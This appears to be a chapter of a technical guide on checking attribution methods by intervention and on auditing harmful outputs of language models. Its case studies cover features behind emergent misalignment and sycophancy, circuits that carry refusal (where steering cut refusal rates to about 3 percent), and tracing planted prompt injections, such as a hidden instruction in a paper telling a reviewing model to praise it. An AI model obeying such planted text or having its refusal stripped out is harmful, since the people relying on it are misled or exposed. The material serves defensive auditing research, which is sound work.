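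Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define the task first and then look for a method that solves it directly. Under this approach, a score is trustworthy if it predicts what happens when the model's input changes. But good predictions don't guarantee that people will find an explanation useful. In experiments with 1,150 participants, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found that no faithfulness metric predicted which attribution methods would help people in practice.

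The two sides disagree less about failed axioms than about satisfied ones. If a method fails an axiom that matters for the auditor's question, that is a good reason to doubt its scores. But even if a method provably satisfies every axiom in the table, its scores may not predict anything the auditor needs. Axioms can also guide experiments. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) uses a network to generate input features with a chosen effect on the network's output, then tests whether an attribution method treats those features as an axiom requires. An auditor could do something similar by adding a sentence that leaves the relevant logits almost unchanged and checking that the sentence's score is close to zero.

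## Checking an attribution by intervention

Axioms can't guarantee that attribution scores give useful predictions, so the auditor has to change the model's internal values, run the model again, and compare the result with the prediction from the scores.

### The check, step by step

Suppose $x$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless comparison prompt, and four units determine a logit $y$:

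$$A = 3x, \quad B = \max(0,\, 2x - A), \quad C = x, \quad D = x, \qquad y = A + B + C - 2D$$

On the harmful prompt, $A = 3$, $B = 0$, $C = D = 1$ and $y = 2$. On the comparison prompt, all five are 0. Unit $B$ is a backup that stays at 0 while $A$ is active but rises to 2 if $A$ is removed.

The check starts by ranking the units. Signed path sums give them scores of 3, 0, 1 and −2, so the top two are $A$ and $C$. The influence score discards signs and gives 1/2, 0, 1/6 and 1/3, so its top two are $A$ and $D$. The auditor then removes the top units by setting them to their values from the comparison prompt, and lets all other units recompute. Next, the auditor runs the reverse test, keeping only the top units and replacing all the others.

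| Units | Signed score | $y$ with these removed | $y$ with only these kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $B$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $C$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $D$ | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| $A$ and $C$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $A$ and $D$ | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average of all six pairs | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

These results mean little without a comparison. Removing the top pair by signed score lowers $y$ from 2 to 0, while removing a random pair lowers it to 1.67 on average. Removing the top pair by influence score raises $y$ to 3, which is worse than a random choice. On a real model, the auditor should also try simple rankings, such as the size of each unit's activation or its position in the prompt, and use a more complicated measure only if it beats them.

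The last step compares the predicted sign and size of each effect with the actual change. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the size of influence scores, but not for their sign. In the small network, removing $C$ and $D$ changes $y$ exactly as the signed scores predict. Removing $A$ should lower $y$ by 3 but lowers it by only 1, because $B$ makes up the other 2. If we hold $B$ at 0 while removing $A$, $y$ falls by 3. The score therefore correctly measures what $A$ contributed on this run, but doesn't predict the effect of switching $A$ off.

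The table also shows that keeping units can mislead. Keeping only $B$ gives a $y$ of exactly 2, as in the full network, although $B$ did nothing in the original run.

### What replaces a removed unit

Setting a unit to zero is simple, but the unit may never be zero on real text. Replacing its value with its average over many prompts is more typical, though perhaps no single prompt produces that average. Resampling copies the unit's value from a comparison prompt, so the value is always one the model can produce.

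The choice of replacement values affects which parts of the model look important. For *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used edge attribution patching to score the edges of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. They then measured how far the best-scoring edges were from reproducing the model's behaviour, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random edges get 0.75. The result was 0.03 when they scored the edges with resampled values, 0.29 with averages, and 0.30 with constants trained to do as little damage as possible. However, they tested all three sets of edges with resampled values, which favours the set scored the same way.

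With resampling, the result also depends on the comparison prompt. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing them. When the comparison prompt had three unrelated names and no repetition, one induction head ranked second out of 144. When the prompt only swapped John and Mary, none of the four induction heads in the known circuit ranked in the top 26. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so comparing against it can't reveal the heads that detect repetition.

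The auditor must also decide whether to freeze the attention weights. Freezing them tests whether a unit's content reached the output along the routes the model used. But it hides any effect the unit has on where later heads attend, so removing the first-layer head that guides an induction head would seem harmless. To test whether switching off a unit would prevent the output, the auditor has to recompute the attention weights, as the deployed model would.

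### Self-repair

Later layers often compensate for a missing part, as $B$ does for $A$. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Three heads help write the correct name in the John and Mary task, where the logit difference between the names is 2.57. Removing all three heads changes that difference by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant.

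Normalization can cause some self-repair without any backup. Suppose the residual vector is (6, 8), and one head supplied half of it, (3, 4). Dividing the vector by its length gives (0.6, 0.8) with or without the head, so removing the head seems to have no effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that normalization can make up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and measured on the tokens where each head matters most.

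Backups are hard to find in the intact model. In the small network, a fifth unit that always outputs 0 and feeds $y$ with weight 1 would have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as $B$. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on these three measurements can always separate a dormant backup from a useless unit. They instead measure each unit's ablation effect twice, once with the primary units present and once with them removed, and rank units by how much the effect grows. The effect of ablating $B$ grows from 0 to 2.

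In GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a known backup head above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, so the result depends on which heads are removed. The test's main limitation is that the auditor must already know the primary units.

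Another approach is to hold later components at their original values, as we did with $B$. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) averages over many random choices of which components to hold. When no components were held in the John and Mary task, removing the primary heads had an effect of 0.14 and removing the backups had an effect of 0.74, so the backups looked more important. With the averaging, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. But holding every later head made the paper's search for important heads less successful on GPT-2 and Llama.

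The label "backup" can also be misleading. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble the primary heads had about the same effect whether or not the primaries were present. A different backup lowered performance on the task in the intact model but raised it after they removed the primaries.

### One unit or many

The two directions of patching can disagree greatly about one unit. The primary head with the largest effect when restored in the comparison run added 2.575 to the logit difference, but removing it from the actual run lowered the difference by only 0.294. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the output when the model runs on prompt $r$ and the unit has its value from prompt $m$, with 1 for the actual prompt and 0 for the comparison. The removal effect minus the restoration effect is

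$$Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

For unit $A$ in the small network, this is 2 − 1 − 3 + 0 = −2. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues call it an interaction effect, because it measures how much the unit's effect depends on the rest of the model. It is zero if the later layers are linear over the relevant range, and it tends to be small if the two prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.92 when the comparison prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it had unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

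Groups of units also interact. Removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while removing only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads push the output toward the correct name while the circuit is intact, and toward the wrong one once it is removed. Individual effects don't add up to the joint effect, so an auditor who recommends disabling a group of components should test that exact group.

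### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardizes the test of keeping only the top-ranked parts. Its four tasks are the John and Mary sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. If $m(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, its faithfulness is

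$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. Instead of choosing one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues test ten, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges, and calculate two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be high, and it improves when a circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the model does. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) should be low, and any difference from the model worsens it. In the small network, keeping $A$ and $C$ gives $f = 2$, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. CMD is usually more relevant for an audit because the aim is to explain what the model did.

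In tests by Mueller and colleagues in 2025, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over points between the two inputs, did best overall. Patching each edge separately measures that edge's effect exactly, but it was less reliable. On the John and Mary task, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen. In a fifth model, trained to contain a known circuit, patching each edge separately identified the true edges less well than random scores did. Because the method is slow, they had to use fewer examples for it, but they also note that the effects of changing single edges may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

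Later that year, three teams entered eight methods in a shared task based on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging the scores of four existing methods worked especially well for CPR. On GPT-2 small, averaging reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the 2025 leader.

Matryoshka Attribution, by Arora and colleagues, now leads the official ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It gives each part a trainable score. At every training step, it picks a random circuit size, shifts the parts outside the top-scoring group of that size toward their comparison values, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer.

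A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits prefer the correct answer 5.6 times as strongly as the model does. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested Matryoshka Attribution's released circuits of whole components and found an average CMD of 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their own method, JuntaLearner. Matryoshka Attribution still recovers the behaviour with fewer components, and it leads on faithfulness when the score caps every value at 1 and gives more weight to small circuits.

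The same researchers argue that keeping a circuit isn't a sufficient test. They also remove it, and they subtract the average damage that the removal does to other tasks. These are average scores for attention heads on 15 combinations of model and task, with more weight on small circuits and higher values better:

| Ranking of heads | Keep only | Remove | Remove, minus other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
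| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Removing one head at a time, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching, signed | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Edge attribution patching, absolute | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Removing one head at a time did almost as well as the new method, despite self-repair. An auditor with enough compute should include single-head removal among the simple rankings. The last column matters for harmful outputs because a component whose removal stops a harmful answer may be one that the model needs for every answer.

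A comparison between two models can reverse depending on the circuit size or threshold chosen. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two versions of GPT-2 small, one trained to resist small disturbances of its inputs. The ordinary version needed fewer edges than the resistant one to reach 70 percent faithfulness (512 against 1,000) but more to reach 95 percent (16,000 against 2,000).

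Circuits of the same size can also differ greatly in accuracy depending on the method used to find them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients kept only 2 to 15 percent of the original accuracy in the four larger Pythia models tested. Equally large circuits from ACDC, which searches for edges it can remove without much effect, kept 79 to 99 percent. A method can therefore rank individual edges well and still produce a circuit that doesn't work.

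### Harmful edges and unstable signs

For CMD, the benchmark ranks edges by absolute score, since a faithful circuit should include parts that work against the correct answer. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that this can select too many harmful edges. The same problem occurs in the small network when the circuit keeps $A$ and $D$. The circuit then gives $y = 1$, half the true value, because it includes $D$ but omits $C$, which partly offsets $D$.

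As a remedy, they reserve a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fill the rest by absolute score. In GPT-2 small, this lowered CMD on the validation data from 0.041 to 0.022. The best share differed between tasks, and the method made CMD worse in three of the six combinations of model and task. On the test data, they combined this method with a more exact way of assembling the circuit, and CMD improved slightly in four of the six combinations.

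The sign of a score can also depend on which prompts the auditor uses. Nikankin and colleagues resampled their data ten times and rescored the edges each time. In two combinations of model and task, 9.1 and 6.5 percent of edges scored positive in some samples and negative in others. Dropping edges without a consistent sign raised CPR on the validation data in all six combinations, for example from 2.93 to 3.19 in GPT-2 small, but made CMD worse in four of them. This filtering therefore helps find parts that reliably support an answer, but doesn't necessarily help reproduce everything the model does. An auditor can use the same resampling to decide which signs are stable enough to report.

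### Masks chosen by an adversary

Tests that keep a circuit usually replace everything outside it at once. If those parts are unimportant, replacing only some of them should make no difference either. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested this on a language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into many simple pieces and looked for the pieces behind a particular prediction. An optimizer then searched for the combination of full and partial removals of the other pieces that did the most damage.

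On "The prince lost his crown", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512 after "lost". A graph of 160 pieces raised it to 1.000 when everything else was absent. Under adversarial masking, the probability fell to 0.383. For "The princess lost her crown", a much smaller graph did worse:

| Prediction | Pieces in graph | Full model | Everything else removed | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
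| "his" | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.383 |
| "her" | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| "her" | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

Bushnaq and colleagues had already selected the two large graphs to withstand adversarial masking, so even these graphs are incomplete. The six pieces are enough to produce "her" when nothing competes with them. In the full model, some other pieces favour different words, and others suppress those pieces. Removing all the other pieces together hides both effects. A probability for "her" far above the full model's is a sign that this has happened.

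The small network behaves similarly. Keeping only $B$ reproduces $y = 2$ exactly, but an adversary can lower $y$ to 0 by leaving $D$ active. Keeping $A$ and $C$ gives $y = 4$, and the adversary can lower it only to 2, its value in the full network, by leaving $D$ active.

A test on brackets supports the adversarial version. The model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one layer's attention output pieces from the full model lowered this to 0.015. Removing them from the graph lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masking, but left it at about 1.000 under the ordinary test, where everything outside the graph was absent. An auditor using the ordinary test would have concluded that these pieces didn't matter.

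Passing an ordinary sufficiency test shows that a circuit can produce the output in isolation, but not that the model produced it that way or that the omitted parts are irrelevant. Requiring robustness to every possible removal is too strict, though. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an adversary can combine random noise from many unused parts into a large effect that would almost never occur otherwise. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might realistically make.

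### When to drop the attribution

An auditor should drop an attribution if removing its top units affects the output no more than removing random units of the same kind and number, even after holding likely backups fixed. Wrong signs on the highest-scoring units are just as serious. It is best to set the standard before the test, for example that removing the top units must affect the output more than removing at least 95 of 100 random sets does.

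In the small network, the influence score fails the intervention check. Removing $A$ and $D$ raises $y$ by 1. If we hold $B$ at 0, removing them lowers $y$ by 1, which is less than the average drop of 1.33 for pairs chosen from $A$, $C$ and $D$. The signed score passes, since removing $A$ and $C$ with $B$ held at 0 lowers $y$ by 4, exactly as predicted.

A weak result for one unit is not enough to reject a ranking, because self-repair may explain it. The auditor can still report that $A$ contributed 3 to the logit on this prompt, but not that switching off $A$ would lower the logit by 3. With $B$ free to respond, switching off $A$ lowers the logit by 1, which is the figure someone needs if they want to prevent the output.

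## Auditing harmful outputs: cases and what to report

Unlike completions of the John and Mary sentences, harmful answers usually run to many tokens and have no single correct alternative. Researchers have still used attribution to study misaligned advice, refusals and documents with hidden instructions. They investigated a different question in each case, so each case supports a different kind of conclusion.

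### Features behind misaligned answers

A model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information can start to behave badly on other subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the features responsible in one such model at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Theirs typically has 2 million features, which they call latents.

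An earlier OpenAI method compared the misaligned model with an ordinary one and selected the features whose activations differed most. That method needs two closely related models, and a feature can become more active without affecting the answer. The new method scores features in the misaligned model alone. The researchers sampled this model to get 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, then looked for features that favoured the misaligned answer.

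For feature $i$ at prompt token $t$, the score for one answer is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation vector at a middle layer, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-loss, the negative log-probability of the answer. The formula is gradient times input, with the average activation as the baseline. It estimates how much the answer's log-probability would fall if the feature had its average value.

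Suppose a feature has a value of 3 on a prompt and 1 on average. If each unit of the feature's value raises the log-probability of the misaligned answer by 0.2 and lowers that of the acceptable answer by 0.1, the 2 units above average give scores of 0.4 and −0.2. The difference is 0.6, so the feature multiplies the odds of the misaligned answer over the acceptable one by about 1.8.

The activations on the prompt are the same for both answers, because no position depends on later ones, so only the gradients differ. Subtracting the scores therefore gives a contrastive score with whole answers as target and foil, without having to find the one token where the answer went wrong. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the differences over tokens and pairs and kept the 100 highest-scoring features.

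The researchers tested these features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model generates text. They subtracted each feature in the misaligned model and added it in a separate, well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the answers. Many of the 100 features reduced misalignment in the first model or increased it in the second. Ranking features by activation difference found fewer that did either, and the top 100 from that ranking changed behaviour less on average.

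The results were similar in a study of 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both studies. It promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Adding it had a stronger effect than adding any other feature tested, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent.

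Adding a feature to a well-behaved model shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, but an auditor wants to know whether it did. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned model tests this more directly. That test still measures the effect on newly sampled answers, so it supports a claim about the model's general behaviour more than one about a particular answer.

The score satisfies the null player axiom, the sign requirement and linearity, but violates completeness. The features also overlap, because 2 million directions can't all be perpendicular in a space with only thousands of dimensions. When two features point the same way, both get full credit. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the estimate is also poor if the gradient changes between a feature's average and actual values, as it does with saturation. The scores are a good way to choose which features to test, but they don't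 measure what share of the output each feature is responsible for.

### Circuits for refusal and sycophancy

When steering changes a behaviour, it may work through a different mechanism from the one the model normally uses. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) examined this for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

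The refusal direction is the difference between the average residual vectors on harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal coordinate measures how far a vector extends along this direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu divided the model at layer 15 and searched each side with edge attribution patching, averaging the gradients over five points. The reconstruction circuit consists of earlier edges that restore the coordinate after the researchers delete the refusal direction, and the transmission circuit of later edges that carry the effect of steering to the output.

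The sycophancy analysis used two directions, one measured at the end of the prompt and the other over the answer. The table shows how much of the effect each circuit recovers when only its edges keep their original values, and how much disappears when only its edges lose them. Values above 100 percent mean the circuit overshoots the full effect.

| Circuit | Edges | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
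| Refusal, reconstruction | 699 | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Refusal, transmission | 8,000 | 87.1% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy, reconstruction (prompt direction) | 16,451 | 101.3% | 87.4% |
| Sycophancy, reconstruction (answer direction) | 14,656 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Sycophancy, transmission (answer direction) | 2,998 | 91.6% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy, from instruction to output | 99,979 | 76.8% | 100.2% |

The refusal reconstruction circuit contains 0.27 percent of the candidate edges. To test behaviour, the researchers used a larger set, the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. The model normally refused 93.8 percent of 64 harmful prompts. It refused 95.3 percent when the researchers changed the values of all edges outside this set, and 20.3 percent when they changed only the values of the edges in it.

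Removing the 3,000 edges also lowered the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt from 4.9 to −9.7, while removing each of three random sets left them near 4.6. Restoring only the refusal coordinate at layer 15 brought the log-odds back to 4.1, recovering 94 percent of the loss, so removing the edges reduced refusal almost entirely by changing that coordinate.

Steering against refusal lowered the refusal rate from 98.4 to 3.1 percent. When steering could act only through the transmission circuit, the rate fell to 9.4 percent. Blocking that circuit eliminated the effect of steering.

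Dividing the search at layer 15 also produced a smaller circuit. A reconstruction circuit joined to a separate later circuit had 10,699 edges in total and recovered 85.6 percent of the effect. A direct search from input to output needed 21,605 edges to find a connected circuit that recovered about as much.

For sycophancy, steering along the answer direction again worked through a small circuit, but this direction explained little of the sycophancy that instructions caused. The researchers told the model to be sycophantic, then set its coordinate along the answer direction to the value it had under the opposite instruction. This removed 30 percent of the model's shift toward the sycophantic answer, while replacing the whole residual state at that layer removed 81 percent.

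A circuit of 9,776 edges, found from the instructions themselves, was necessary but not sufficient for sycophancy. Removing it lowered the average sycophancy score from 82 to 20, but keeping only this circuit gave a score of 27. Keeping only a circuit ten times as large gave 75, close to the normal score of 81.

An auditor who reported the small transmission circuit as the cause of sycophancy would have been wrong. In the refusal study, the researchers deleted a direction instead of changing the prompt, so the circuit doesn't show which words caused a refusal. They also tested only one model.

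The edge scores are linear in the target, and an edge into a component that never affects the target has a score of zero. But the scores don't add up to the change in output, because an effect that passes through several edges is counted once for each edge. The conclusions about routes therefore depend on the experiments that kept or removed whole circuits.

### Tracing an output to a passage

An attacker can hide instructions in a document that a model will read (prompt injection) or plant false information in a database it searches (knowledge corruption). The auditor then needs to find which passages led to the output. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) compared ten methods for finding the planted passages.

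For prompt injection, they inserted the same instruction at five random places in each context and divided the text into 100-word passages. One of the datasets, MuSiQue, has contexts of about 11,000 words. For knowledge corruption, they planted five false texts per question in a database and retrieved 50 texts. Each method had to name five passages, and precision is the fraction of these that the attacker had planted. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts:

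| Method | Injection: precision | Seconds | Corruption: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
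| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head, and *TracLLM* (2025) searches for influential passages by testing groups of them. Leave-one-out did badly, as expected from the OR case, because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others. Giving the model each passage alone works well here because any one copy is enough. For injections, this simple test was nearly as accurate as AttnTrace and took a fifth of the time.

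AttnTrace averages the attention from the output's tokens to the five most attended tokens in each passage, over all heads and layers. If several passages call for the same output, attention is divided among them. The method therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each with 40 percent of the passages, and averages the results. If five passages call for the same output, a subset contains two of them on average, so each competes with fewer others for attention.

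Wang, Geng and colleagues also tested pairs of passages that produce the output only when both are present, as in the AND case. AttnTrace and TracLLM both found 98 percent of the passages in the injection test, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389.

Like rollout, AttnTrace violates every axiom in the earlier table that applies to it. Its high precision shows that it can find planted instructions, but its scores aren't shares of responsibility.

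Removal tests give stronger evidence. With three copies of the instruction in each context, six kinds of injection attack succeeded 57 to 86 percent of the time. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest cut their success rate to at most 3 percent. Removing five passages at random would rarely delete all three copies from a context with more than 100 passages.

The auditor doesn't always need access to the model that wrote the output. Wang, Geng and colleagues used the attention weights of Llama 3.1 8B to trace answers by GPT-5. Removing the passages they identified reduced the success rate of an attack on GPT-5 from 60 percent to 0.

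AttnTrace also traced GPT-4o-mini's review of a research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise the paper. It searched the 18,350-word paper in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the instruction first. However, the method always returns some passages, even from a harmless document, so someone still has to read them or check them with a detector. One detector, DataSentinel, flagged every clean context when it read the full text, but only 6 percent when it read the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest.

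A low score doesn't rule a passage out either. Removing a passage may change little if the model has already learned its content, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They compared rankings of passages before and after fine-tuning a model on some of the same knowledge. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap was only 0.36 to 0.43 across four methods, where identical rankings would score 1. A retrieved page of dangerous instructions could therefore score near zero even though it supports the harmful answer.

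Attention weights also can't show whether a passage made the output less likely. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each token a signed score that estimates how masking it would change the log-probability of the response. Computing these scores requires gradients.

The passage responsible for an AI agent's action can depend on which part of the action the auditor asks about. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent cancelled, while an earlier message explains which reservation number it used.

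Liu and colleagues' method takes the auditor's question as an input and uses the gradients of a small stand-in model. With Granite 3.3-2B as the stand-in, it ranked the correct source first 57 percent of the time and took 2.8 seconds, while ContextCite did so 38 percent of the time and took 16 seconds. With Qwen3.5-2B, however, leave-one-out was more accurate than their method, at 45 percent against 38. They stress that they trace an action through the visible history, not through the acting model's internal computation.

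### What access each measure needs

| Access | Measures |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Leave-one-out, Shapley values and ContextCite, for parts of the prompt |
| Attention weights | Attention rollout, attention flow, AttnTrace |
| Gradients | Gradient times input, integrated gradients, relevance propagation |
| Gradients and activations of components | Edge attribution patching, conductance |
| A trained feature dictionary as well | Latent attribution, influence scores |

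The measures in the first row usually need the probability of a fixed answer. If a company's interface doesn't provide it, the auditor can generate many answers for each version of the prompt and count the harmful ones. To test internal units by intervention, the auditor must also be able to change activations during a run. The auditor can use a stand-in model to look for passages to remove, but not to identify which component of the original model was responsible.

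Outside evaluators gained more access to leading companies in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models, were getting "employee-like access". The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted information.

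In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access" and may publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

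OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but agreed that they didn't meet the promise. By early December, Apollo Research had said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits could keep Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users.

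The Apollo Research and Transluce pilots concern how models behave and how well the company tests them. Tracing one harmful output through a model's layers is a different task that requires gradients or activations, and access described as "employee-like" may not include either.

### A reporting form

Readers can judge an attribution only if they know the choices behind it. This form lists those choices and the results that readers need, with the OpenAI study of emergent misalignment as an example:

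| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The number that the scores explain | Log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the acceptable one, for 35 pairs |
| Units | What can receive credit | Sparse autoencoder features at one middle layer |
| Comparison case | What replaces each unit's actual value | The feature's average value over many prompts |
| Edge weights | What the number on each edge measures | The gradient of the target along the feature's direction, with one edge from each feature to the target |
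| Combining rule | How the weights become scores | Multiply by the feature's distance from its average, then average over prompt tokens and pairs |
| Axioms violated | Those that matter for the audit question | Completeness |
| Unexplained share | How much of the effect the reported units leave out | Not reported |
| Intervention results | Sign and size of the effects, compared with random units | Many of the top 100 features changed misalignment in the expected direction; the largest increase was 53 percent |
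| Stability across paraphrases | Whether the top units stay the same when the prompt is reworded | Not reported |
| Stability across baseline inputs | Whether they stay the same with another comparison case | Not reported |

An auditor could fill in the missing items with further runs. To find the unexplained share, the auditor would set all 100 features to their average values at the same time, because their separate effects may overlap. Suppose the misaligned answer's advantage in log-probability is 3 on the original run, 1 with these features at their averages, and 0 with the whole layer at its average. The 100 features then account for two thirds of the effect, leaving one third unexplained.

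To test stability, the auditor would reword the prompts, rescore the features and count how many of the top 100 remain. The auditor could also change the comparison case by taking the averages from ordinary health questions instead of a broad mix of prompts. A feature that responds to any medical topic would then score close to zero on a health question, while one specific to bad advice should keep its high score.
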